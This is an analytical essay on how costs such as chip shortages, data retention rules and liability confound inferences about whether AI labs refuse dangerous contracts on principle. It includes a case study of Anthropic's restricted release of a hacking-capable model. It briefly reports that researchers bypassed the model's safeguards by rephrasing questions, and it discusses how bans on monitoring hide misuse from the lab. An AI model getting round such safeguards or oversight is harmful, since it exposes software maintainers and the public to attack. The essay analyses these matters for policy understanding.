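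Storing the text is cheap, since thirty days of the police agency's conversations and summaries would take up about 31 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. The larger cost is lost business. Banks, hospitals and law firms have duties of confidentiality that make it hard to let another company hold their data. Anthropic acknowledged in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that many of them found models with data retention difficult to use. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, listed data retention among several likely reasons for Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth, along with unpopular models and strong competition from OpenAI.

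Anthropic compromised by letting customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Customers pay for the storage but not for the safeguards. Anthropic's automated systems still look for misuse, but they send warnings to the customer's staff, with no human review at Anthropic. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August 2026. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by late November, Anthropic's enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

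This arrangement suits a bank, which wants to know if a thief is using an employee's password. It works much worse when the customer's leaders have ordered the misuse. If the police agency's program is unlawful, the warning goes to the people running it. Anthropic can still block individual requests and enforce its Usage Policy, but it may never learn enough to know when it should. On a classified network, it may see even less. A ban on monitoring therefore saves the lab a little money but makes *H* higher and harder to estimate. The lab can respond by asking for an independent audit, offering a less capable model or refusing the contract.

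Anthropic's retention rule depends on a model's abilities. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company designates models whose abilities substantially exceed those of earlier models and would raise the risk from misuse. By default, a bank that uses Fable 5.2 to tidy its spreadsheets comes under the rule. The police agency could avoid the rule by choosing an older model, which would probably summarise conversations well enough.

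### Liability and reputation

Insurance turns an uncertain loss into a known annual premium, but commercial policies commonly exclude war, so a lab that sells to a military may have to bear some of the risk itself. Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any one insurer, or perhaps the whole industry, could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurers may also lack the expertise to cover such an incident, according to EconoTimes' report on the same prospectus, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

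A risk that nobody will insure should make a lab more careful, but only up to a point, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a use has a one in a thousand chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion. If the lab is worth $1 trillion, its expected loss is at most $1 billion, and a lab that cared only about profit would ignore the other $4 billion.

Smaller harms can also cost the lab nothing. For example, people won't sue over a model reading their messages if they never learn that it did. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that Anthropic had said little about the risks to people other than investors. Anthropic did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but a prospectus is meant to inform people who may buy the stock, so it is a poor guide to harms that will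 never affect the company's finances.

Concern for its reputation can lead a lab to either accept or refuse a contract. Customers and staff may leave a lab that helps with surveillance, but refusing can also hurt a lab's reputation and sales. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on military use. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

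A lab that fears this kind of reaction must add the expected cost of refusing to the left side of the rule, next to *R*. In the worked contract, a lab with no spare chips lost $300 million by accepting the agency's offer. If refusing carried a 10% chance of losing $3 billion in other business, its expected cost would also be $300 million, and the lab would have no financial reason to prefer either choice. A powerful customer can therefore persuade a lab that is short of chips to accept without offering a higher price.

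### Costs that follow the danger

We can test whether a cost depends on how dangerous a use is by comparing two projects that require the same work but serve different purposes. Suppose a national library wants summaries of a hundred million old letters a day. If the letters are as long as the police agency's conversations, the library needs the same number of tokens and the same chips, and gets the same batch discount. The serving cost and the opportunity cost are therefore the same. The projects differ mainly in *H*, because the library's would help historians while the police agency's would threaten the privacy of a whole country.

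A lab that considered only its finances could easily prefer a police agency to a hospital, even though the police agency is the more dangerous customer. A hospital that wants help in its emergency room needs immediate answers at any hour, has strict privacy duties, and treats patients who may sue if something goes wrong. The police agency's work can wait until night, may run on an older model, and affects people who might never find out about it.

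Classifiers and retention rules are more closely tied to danger because labs designed them to address it. But they depend on certain topics or on the model's abilities, so a harmful use that doesn't involve those topics or need those abilities can avoid most of their cost.

| Feature of the contract | Effect on a lab's willingness to accept | Does it follow the danger? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat fee of about a dollar | Lowers it, unless the lab expects later sales or goodwill | No |
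| Discounted payment by the token | Raises it when chips are idle, lowers it in a shortage | No |
| Guaranteed minimum spend | Raises it, especially under take-or-pay commitments | No |
| Heavy use under a flat fee | Lowers it | No |
| Bulk work that can wait | Raises it | No, and much surveillance is of this kind |
| Instant answers at unpredictable times | Lowers it | No |
| Security approval | Lowers it for the first contract, much less for later ones | Only loosely, since it depends on how sensitive the data is |
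| Dedicated classified hardware | Lowers it before the hardware is in place, raises it afterwards | Only loosely, since it depends on secrecy |
| Misuse classifiers | Lowers it slightly, at about 1% extra computing | Partly, for the topics they cover |
| 30-day data retention | Lowers it if confidentiality rules would drive the customer away | Partly, since it depends on the model's abilities |
| Ban on monitoring | Lowers it if the lab takes hidden misuse seriously | Partly, since honest customers also want privacy |
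| Uninsurable losses | Lowers it | Yes, but only up to what the company could lose |
| Likely retaliation for a refusal | Raises it | No, it depends on the customer's power |

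## What a refusal can and cannot show about a lab's values

When a lab turns down a dangerous contract, people who admire the decision usually reason like this:

1. The lab refused the contract.
2. A lab without scruples would have accepted it.
3. So the lab has scruples.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Outsiders can often confirm that the lab refused, but it is much harder to know what an unscrupulous lab would have done. In the worked contract, a lab with no spare chips would have lost $300 million by accepting the agency's offer. Such a lab would have refused even if it cared only about profit, and its chief executive could have given the same speech about civil liberties. Cost is then a confound, a second possible cause of the refusal besides the lab's values.

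### How far a refusal should change an outsider's mind

In a hypothetical group of 200 labs, 100 are principled and 100 are not. An observer who can't tell them apart should assume that any one lab has a 50% chance of being principled. The police agency makes all of them the same offer, and 90 of the principled labs refuse. The other 10 principled labs accept because they misjudge the harm or believe they can limit it.

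Suppose that 100 of 200 labs are principled, and that 90 of those refuse a risky use. If chips are so scarce that 80 of the 100 unprincipled labs also refuse, on cost alone, then a refusal raises the chance that a lab is principled from 50% to only about 53% (90 of 170). If chips are plentiful and only 10 of the unprincipled labs refuse, a refusal raises that chance to 90% (90 of 100).

Often the observer doesn't know whether the lab was short of chips. If a shortage and a surplus seem equally likely, an unprincipled lab would refuse 45% of the time, and a refusal raises the chance that the lab is principled to 67%. Learning that the lab was short of chips would then lower that estimate to 53%, while learning that it had a surplus would raise it to 90%. Either fact should probably change the estimate more than any statement from the lab's executives.

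The starting estimate also matters. If a lab refuses during a chip shortage, a critic who thought it 20% likely to be principled should move to 22%, and an admirer who thought it 80% likely should move to 82%. If it refuses with chips to spare, they should move to 69% and 97%. Disagreements about a refusal during a shortage therefore mostly reflect what people already believed.

A single shortage may cause a lab to refuse ten requests, in which case the later refusals add almost no evidence about its values. If the ten refusals during a shortage were independent, they would together raise a 50% probability to about 76%.

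Under the decision rule from the worked contract, a refusal by a lab with idle chips implies that it put H, the expected loss from harm, above roughly $200 million, but a refusal by a lab whose chips are fully used implies nothing about H. An outsider can learn about H only from a costly refusal, meaning one that gives up business that would have been profitable after opportunity cost. Even then, the lab may have been protecting itself rather than the public.

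### Signals that cost some labs more than others

Employers have a similar problem when they hire people whose ability they can't observe. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked when employers could infer ability from an applicant's education. In his main example, less able workers are worth 1 to an employer and more able workers are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less able workers 1, in money and effort, and the more able workers half as much. For simplicity, Spence assumed that education doesn't make anyone more productive.

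The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a certain level of education, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else, so reaching that level raises a worker's wage by 1. It costs a less able worker *y\**, which isn't worth paying if *y\** is above 1. It costs a more able worker half of *y\**, which is worth paying if *y\** is below 2. If *y\** is between 1 and 2, only the more able workers get the education, and the employer can tell the groups apart. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing, however expensive the education was.

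A refusal can distinguish a principled lab from an unprincipled one in the same way. Suppose both have idle chips and would give up $200 million by refusing the agency. The principled lab thinks that sparing the public is worth $150 million, so its net loss from refusing is only $50 million. Refusing may also bring rewards, such as easier recruitment and more trust from customers. Both labs accept if these rewards are worth less than $50 million, and both refuse if they are worth more than $200 million, so observers can tell the labs apart only if the rewards are somewhere in between. In a chip shortage, both labs would save $300 million by refusing, so both refuse even without rewards.

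Spence also found stable outcomes in which everyone gets the education, so it conveys no information. People still get it because employers would assume that anyone without it was less productive. Usage policies may work the same way. Once several labs have published restrictions on surveillance, another lab's restriction hardly distinguishes it, but a lab that dropped its restriction would attract suspicion.

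The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, applied costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It defined them as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. It described four kinds:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
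- Sunk costs are built in from the start, such as investment in testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due in the future, such as the cost of continued verification.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender may recover them later. Research that makes models easier to interpret is an example.

A refusal during a chip shortage costs the lab nothing. A public promise made at the same time may still be informative, because the lab will have to either keep it or publicly break it when chips are plentiful.

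For a refusal to show a lab's values, the lab must also have expected what it would lose. Anthropic held back its first Claude chatbot before ChatGPT came out, and chief executive Dario Amodei later said this had lost the company the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. Anthropic could hardly have known how popular ChatGPT would become. The delay is evidence that it would give up some revenue for caution, but not that it would knowingly have given up the lead.

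### Mixed motives

*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) models people who may do a good deed because they care about the cause, are paid, or want others to think well of them. An observer sees only the deed, which reflects the sum of these motives. Payment makes the deed weaker evidence of altruism because it attracts people who mainly want the money.

In a simple version of the model, altruism and love of money vary independently, and everyone cares equally about reputation. The weight that an observer should give the deed as evidence of altruism is then

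**1 / (1 + y² × G / A)**

Here *y* is the rate of payment, *G* is the variance in how much people value money, and *A* is the variance in their altruism. If *G* and *A* are equal, the weight is 1 when *y* is 0, 1/2 when *y* is 1, and 1/5 when *y* is 2. A chip shortage in effect pays a lab to refuse. In the worked contract, that payment is $300 million, so the refusal should carry little weight as evidence of the lab's values.

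Bénabou and Tirole discuss an experiment in which Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson invited 238 people to join a blood donor program. Without payment, 52% of the women agreed. Only 30% agreed when offered about $7, but 53% did when they could give the money to charity. The men's rate changed much less. One explanation is that the women cared more than the men about appearing compassionate, to others or to themselves, and that taking payment undermined that appearance. A lab that wants credit for refusing a use on principle has a similar reason not to mention that it is short of chips.

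Publicity also makes a good deed harder to interpret, because some people care much more than others about how they look. A refusal that a lab announces in a press release is therefore weaker evidence of its values than one a journalist discovers a year later, but outsiders mostly hear about the announced ones.

Executives may also be wrong about their own motives. Bénabou and Tirole point out that people remember what they did more easily than why they did it, and often have an incentive to remember flattering reasons. An executive who turned down the police agency during a shortage may later sincerely remember doing so on principle.

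### When either reason would have been enough

A shortage does not prove that a lab lacked principles. Suppose the lab had no spare chips but would have refused the police agency even if it had. Either reason was enough on its own, so removing one would not have changed the decision, and there may be no answer to which was the "real" reason. To predict what the lab will do next year, an outsider needs to know whether its principles alone would have led it to refuse. In the example with 200 labs, a refusal during a shortage still slightly raised the chance that a lab was principled, though critics sometimes treat the discovery of a shortage as proof of hypocrisy.

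The argument over why Anthropic withheld Mythos is partly of this kind. Ben Thompson argues more generally, in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, that the company's leaders sincerely believe their safety arguments and that the resulting policies keep turning out to be good for business. If he is right, collecting more of these decisions won't show which motive is behind them, because sincere concern and self-interest would lead to the same ones. An observer has to look for decisions in which safety and profit conflict.

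Thompson cited the 30-day data retention rule as one example. He suspected that unless the rule drove many customers away, Anthropic would eventually train its models on the data. The later compromise with enterprise customers made such training less likely, but it probably helped sales too.

### Acceptance can mislead too

Accepting an offer can make a lab look less principled than it is. If labs had plentiful chips and no financial pressure, 10 of the 100 principled labs and 90 of the 100 unprincipled ones would accept the police agency's offer, so a lab that accepted would have a 10% chance of being principled.

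Now suppose that the labs owe money for idle chips under take-or-pay commitments and some are running out of cash. Half of the principled labs accept a risky use, along with 95% of the unprincipled ones. A lab that accepts now has about a 34% chance of being principled. There is some merit in defining a principled lab as one that never gives way under pressure, but then nobody could identify one until it had come close to bankruptcy.

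A lab that accepts military work may also simply fear the kind of retaliation that Anthropic faced from the Pentagon.

### When values affect costs

A lab's costs depend partly on what it chooses to sell and how much capacity it orders, and its values may influence those choices. Amodei told Bloomberg's Emily Chang in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that a company whose business model conflicts with its values will either betray those values or become irrelevant. He said Anthropic had concentrated on business customers partly because consumer products encourage companies to maximize the time people spend using them.

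Suppose two labs are founded in the same year. The first lab's founders decide never to depend on surveillance work, and they build up enough business customers to fill all their chips. The second lab's founders build data centres for police and intelligence agencies. Five years later, a police agency approaches both labs. The first refuses and loses nothing, while the second accepts because its data centres would otherwise stand idle. Refusing would cost the two labs different amounts because of their founders' values, but an analyst who corrected for cost would miss this and conclude that neither decision revealed anything about values.

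Statisticians call a variable like this a mediator because it lies on the path from cause to effect. Correcting for it removes part of the effect the analyst is trying to measure.

This argument is easy to abuse, since any successful company can claim afterwards that it chose its business model on principle. Selling to businesses has also made Anthropic a great deal of money. The claim would be more convincing if the founders had turned down a business model that looked more profitable at the time, or had written down their reasons before they knew which would be profitable. The protection may not last if demand falls short of the capacity Anthropic has promised to pay for.

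### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that were more than 50% owned by firms based in unsupported regions such as China, even if those companies operated elsewhere. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cited a Financial Times report that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected.

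Anthropic gave its reasons in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and Anthropic feared that its models would end up helping the military. It also said that these customers might use distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers, and then compete with American companies.

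The announcement gave no figure for the lost revenue. According to the summary published with *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said in June 2026 that cutting off China had cost several hundred million dollars when that was a significant fraction of revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2025 was about $1.2 billion.

The ban cost Anthropic much less in immediate profit than in revenue. At its serving margin of 10% to 15% that year, losing $300 million in revenue would have meant losing only $30 million to $45 million in profit, and less if other customers wanted the chips. But margins rose sharply over the next year, so customers who had stayed would have become much more valuable. A young company also needs growing revenue to attract investors. For these reasons, the ban was probably still costly.

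A chip shortage is a poor explanation for the ban. A lab short of chips would raise its prices or drop its lowest-paying customers, and would have no reason to ask who owned its customers. Anthropic also still refuses customers outside its supported regions, although its capacity has grown a great deal since 2025.

Competition is a more plausible rival explanation, because a lab that cared only about profit would also want to stop Chinese companies from copying its models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) pointed out that Amodei had already called for technology sanctions on China, particularly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an advanced model. He has kept supporting limits on chip exports even though some chip makers disagree, and this consistency suggests that he means it. But those limits would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

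The ban also excludes buyers based on who owns them, regardless of how they would use the model. A Chinese-owned shop can't get help with product descriptions, although the work is harmless. The decision is fairly good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue to limit who gets access to powerful AI, but much weaker evidence about whether it would refuse to help an American police agency read everyone's messages.

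### OpenAI's withdrawal of Sora

On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, an app for making short AI videos that it had launched six months earlier. An observer might easily have thought the closure was a response to harm. According to OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026), experts and advocacy groups had complained about realistic deepfakes and nonconsensual images. OpenAI had restricted videos of public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr., but only after protests from families and an actors' union.

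The reasons OpenAI gave at the time had little to do with harm. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) mentioned the company's focus and growing demand for computing, and said the research team would continue to work on simulations for robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a lot of computing power when all the leading labs were short of it. The app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January its downloads had fallen 45%. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026), described the closure as part of a return to business and coding products before a possible stock market listing.

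OpenAI lost a deal in which Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion. But Disney would have received a stake in OpenAI for that money, so losing the investment was not like losing $1 billion in sales. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the deal was entirely in stock warrants, so the licence would not have produced a cash fee either. A source told Axios that no money had changed hands.

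About a week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the decision on the podcast Mostly Human. He again cited resources, saying that OpenAI sometimes has to stop projects that are working so that it can concentrate its computing and researchers on something more important, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* (2026). He also gave a reason based on values. *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end* (Çelebi, 2026) reports him saying that Sora would have needed addictive features to become commercially viable, and that OpenAI wanted to avoid them.

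If that is true, OpenAI's values helped make Sora unprofitable, and an analyst who blamed only the cost would overlook their role. But there is reason to doubt it, because OpenAI had hoped the app would start a new kind of social network, a business that usually depends on holding people's attention. Altman confirmed that OpenAI had rejected a proposal to put Sora's features into ChatGPT, though that would also have used a lot of chips, so OpenAI may have rejected it to save them. Evidence that OpenAI had turned down addictive features while the app was still popular would make Altman's claim more credible.

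The timetable doesn't suggest an emergency either. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gave April 26 as the closing date for the app and September 24 for the API, which let other companies' software use the model. A company mainly worried about deepfakes would probably have moved faster, even though business customers need some notice.

An unprincipled lab in OpenAI's position would very likely have closed Sora too, so the closure is weak evidence of the company's values. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* includes the harsher complaint that companies seem to make changes for business reasons and not because of real harm.

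### Tests that outsiders can apply

The most useful test is whether a refusal persists once the lab has more chips. Amodei said in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that a company with enough demand can get the computing it needs, though it "might just take a month or two". A shortage therefore explains a delay better than it explains a refusal that lasts for years. Using the figures from the 200 labs, a lab that refuses during a shortage and again when it has spare chips has about a 91% chance of being principled. If it accepts the second time, the chance falls to about 11%.

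When a lab changes its answer about a risky use, its values may have changed too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rival countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and identifies two problems that also apply to companies. The people in charge, or their aims, may change, and a sacrifice that is large today may seem trivial once the actor is much more powerful. Losing $300 million was serious for Anthropic in 2025, but by the third quarter of 2026 the company earned that much in less than two days.

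Anthropic has already weakened one safety commitment. The Next Web reported that the new version promises only to match competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The Tech Trenches post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* treats the original commitment as a promise that lasted only while it cost little to keep, but concedes that a timeline can't reveal anyone's intentions. The change is still a good reason not to assume that a lab will keep up a costly refusal from one year to the next.

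Several other tests don't require waiting for new data centres:

- Would a higher price have changed the answer? In the worked contract, a lab that cared only about profit would accept at anything above $500 million, even with no spare chips. If the lab reopens talks when the agency raises its offer, cost was probably a large part of the problem. If it won't name a price at all, cost is a less likely explanation.
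- Had the lab already forbidden the use? A rule that it published when it had chips to spare is better evidence than a reason it gives after refusing.
- Does the stated reason fit the lab's other decisions? Wiblin (2026) applied this test to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. If officials had really feared that AI companies were building something like private nuclear weapons, they should have acted against the whole industry and not just one company. Similarly, a lab that cites civil liberties when it refuses the police should also refuse a private company that wants to read the same messages.
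- Does the lab accept harmless work that costs the same? If the lab takes the national library's contract at the same price and refuses the police agency's, a shortage can't explain the difference.
- Does the lab refuse even a small trial? Summarizing 1,000 conversations a day would cost about $24 at the Fable 5.2 list price, and no lab is too short of chips for that.

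## Why Anthropic withheld Mythos: danger or lack of capacity

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and declined to sell it to the public. The company said the model's abilities made a general release too risky. Critics suspected that Anthropic didn't have enough chips to serve it. Both explanations may be right, and so much changed over the next two months that outsiders still can't fully separate them.

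### The April restriction

The public first learned of the model in March, when a misconfigured website exposed a draft announcement. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the draft warned of a coming wave of models that would exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos on February 24. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes an earlier 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's internal systems. Later tests showed that Mythos could find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's developers don't know about) in major operating systems and web browsers, and could write the code to exploit them without human help. Anthropic wrote that it decided against a general release "largely due to these capabilities".

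Instead of releasing Mythos widely, Anthropic offered it to selected organizations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It said it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less risky Opus model.

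There is good evidence that the abilities were real. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. The maintainers have since fixed it. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a hash, a short code computed from a document. When the company releases the document, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the text hasn't changed. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* also reported that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

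The danger being real does not prove that it was the reason for the restriction, though, and "largely" allows for other reasons. A footnote in the System Card also says that the decision did not stem from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on what precautions dangerous models require. Anthropic therefore can't cite a rule written in advance that would have forced it to withhold Mythos even if it had spare chips.

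### The case for a shortage

Anthropic was clearly short of chips that spring, when its customers were running into usage limits. Amodei said in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that the company had planned for computing to grow tenfold in a year, but that revenue in the first quarter grew at an annualized rate of about 80-fold. He denied that Anthropic had bought too little by any reasonable standard.

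The Financial Times cited sources who said Anthropic was holding off on a wider release until it could serve Mythos reliably. OpenAI suggested something similar in a memo to its investors the day after the announcement. According to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, the memo's subject line was "Compute is the ballgame", and it estimated OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4. In a second memo, quoted by savvymonk, an OpenAI executive called Anthropic's failure to buy enough computing capacity a "strategic misstep".

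OpenAI had an obvious interest in this explanation, since it was competing with Anthropic for the same investors. It also doesn't seem to have had inside knowledge of the Mythos decision. Ghaffary's *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* notes that the memo relied on the analyst Ben Thompson for the idea that a shortage had affected the release, so the memo adds little to what Thompson had already written. The Financial Times' sources are better evidence, although they were anonymous and may have known only part of the reasoning.

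Prices give a rough idea of how much capacity a public release would have needed. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model before June. Patel's estimates imply that about 800 of Anthropic's 2,000 megawatts served customers at the start of the year. If Mythos also needed five times the computing per token, and those customers had moved a fifth of their work to it from Opus, the power needed for that work would have risen from 160 megawatts to 800. Anthropic would have had to find another 640 megawatts while it was struggling to serve its existing customers.

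This estimate is probably too high, because prices follow computing costs only loosely and many customers would have been unwilling to pay five times as much. But even a third of the extra demand would have required more than 200 megawatts, so a full public launch in April would probably have strained Anthropic's service whether or not the model was dangerous.

The restricted program needed far less capacity. If partners had used all $100 million in credits within three months, they would have been spending at a rate of $400 million a year. At $50 million of annual revenue per megawatt, that would take about 8 megawatts, or less than half a percent of Anthropic's capacity.

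### The White House objection

In late April, Anthropic wanted to give Mythos to about 70 more organizations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The White House objected. The Next Web reported that officials worried about misuse and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without degrading the government's own access.

The government had its own access to Mythos to protect, because the National Security Agency was already using the model, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Officials also had a recent reason to worry about misuse, because a small group from a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

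The Wall Street Journal first reported that White House adviser David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, and that its new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to help. This account comes from The Decoder's summary, *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

Anthropic rejected the second objection. "Compute is not a constraint", a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. The spokesperson added that the company was discussing with the government how to bring in more organizations.

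The denial is believable for the 70 additional organizations it covered. If they had used Mythos as heavily as the first 50 or so, they would have needed about 11 more megawatts, which Anthropic could have found. Anthropic also asked for the expansion itself, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had no chips to spare. But the critics' claim was about a release to everyone, which the denial did not address.

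Amodei has reportedly said that Mythos used a very small share of Anthropic's capacity. That fits the estimate above but shares its weakness as evidence. Only a few dozen organizations are allowed to use Mythos, so it would take up few chips even if selling it to everyone would require many.

On June 2, Anthropic gave about 150 more organizations access to Mythos, going well beyond the plan that the White House had opposed. LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing* reported that the company expected to release models of this class to its customers within weeks, once it had finished the safeguards.

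### New chips, new safeguards and Fable 5

By then Anthropic also had more chips. In early May it agreed to rent computing power from Elon Musk's SpaceX, a deal Fortune covered on May 7. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described the SpaceX site as a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of capacity. Because the site was already built, Anthropic could expect to use it much sooner than the 3.5 gigawatts it had ordered through Google and Broadcom, which would only start to arrive in 2027.

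On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the organizations that already had Mythos Preview. Both use the same underlying model, with different safeguards. When a Fable user asks about certain topics in hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Anthropic lifts some of these safeguards for Mythos users.

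For either model, Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output. That was double what Opus 4.8 cost but 60% less than Mythos Preview. By the same method as the earlier estimate, customers who moved a fifth of their work to a model that needs twice the computing of Opus would have added 160 megawatts to Anthropic's load instead of 640. The Memphis site alone could have covered the 160 megawatts.

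Anthropic gave safety as the reason for the timing of the release. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, as saying the release was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". In April, the company had likewise made wider access depend on better safeguards.

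The shortage explanation fits the dates just as well. Anthropic released Fable nine weeks after announcing Mythos, about as long as Amodei said it takes to get more computing capacity. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* listed the new computing deals among the explanations then circulating for the delay.

Anthropic removed both obstacles at about the same time, so we can't tell from the June release which had mattered more. The timing would have been much more informative if the new chips had arrived in May but the safeguards had been delayed until September. Anthropic would then have released the model early in the summer if only the shortage had held it back, and waited for the safeguards if it was worried about hacking.

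### The June export order

Fable 5 was on sale for three days. On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff. In a statement quoted by Stratechery, Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

The order followed a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found that rephrasing a question could get Fable to reveal information about software flaws, according to media reports cited in Roytburg's *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported that Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it.

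Experts disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic said that the few flaws found in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability to find such flaws a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. One of them argued that taking the models offline would hurt defenders as well as attackers. Still, someone had bypassed part of Fable's safeguards within days, which was awkward for Anthropic because it had just cited those safeguards as its reason for releasing the model.

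Anthropic later announced that the government had lifted the export controls, and it restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations with official approval. As of late 2026, anyone can buy Fable 5.2, while Mythos 5.2 is open only to security teams and life scientists whom Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the two still share an underlying model, and they still cost the same. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

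The order makes Anthropic's later actions harder to interpret. Once the government has switched off a company's best product, the company has a commercial reason to be careful about who it lets use the product's hacking abilities, even if it thinks the risk is small. But Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5 to vetted users on June 9, before the order.

### What each explanation predicts

| | If danger was the reason | If a shortage was the reason | What happened | Which it favors |
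| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Release follows new safeguards | Release follows new chips | Chip deal in May, safeguards and release in June | Neither |
| Price | No clear prediction | High at first, lower as capacity grows | $25/$125 in April, $10/$50 in June, $8/$40 by November | Shortage, slightly |
| Who gets access | Defenders, even if they pay little | Customers who pay the most | Maintainers of critical software, with free credits | Danger |
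| Which abilities Anthropic blocks | Those that could do serious harm | None in particular | Hacking, biology, chemistry and some competitive uses | Mostly danger |
| After capacity grows | Limits on dangerous abilities remain | Limits end | Anyone can buy Fable, but Mythos requires vetting | Danger |

The falling price is the best evidence that Mythos Preview was hard to serve. A 60% cut in nine weeks suggests that Anthropic had found a cheaper way to run the model or had more chips to run it on. The initial price may also have been high because it applied to a few large organizations that started with free credits.

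The choice of partners suggests that danger was a reason for withholding Mythos. A lab that was only trying to ration scarce chips would have sold access to the highest bidders. Anthropic gave access to groups that maintain free software, including some with very little money. It also restricted every partner to cybersecurity work, so a bank couldn't use Mythos for help with its accounts even if it was willing to pay $125 per million tokens.

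The comparison between Fable and Mythos is even stronger evidence, because they use the same model at the same price. A question about hacking takes no more computing than an equally long question about tax law, so a shortage of computing gives Anthropic no reason to answer one and not the other. The limits don't save much computing either. Nolan reported that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran entirely on Fable's answers. If Anthropic handed the other 5% to a model that needed half the computing, it would save about 2.5% of the computing.

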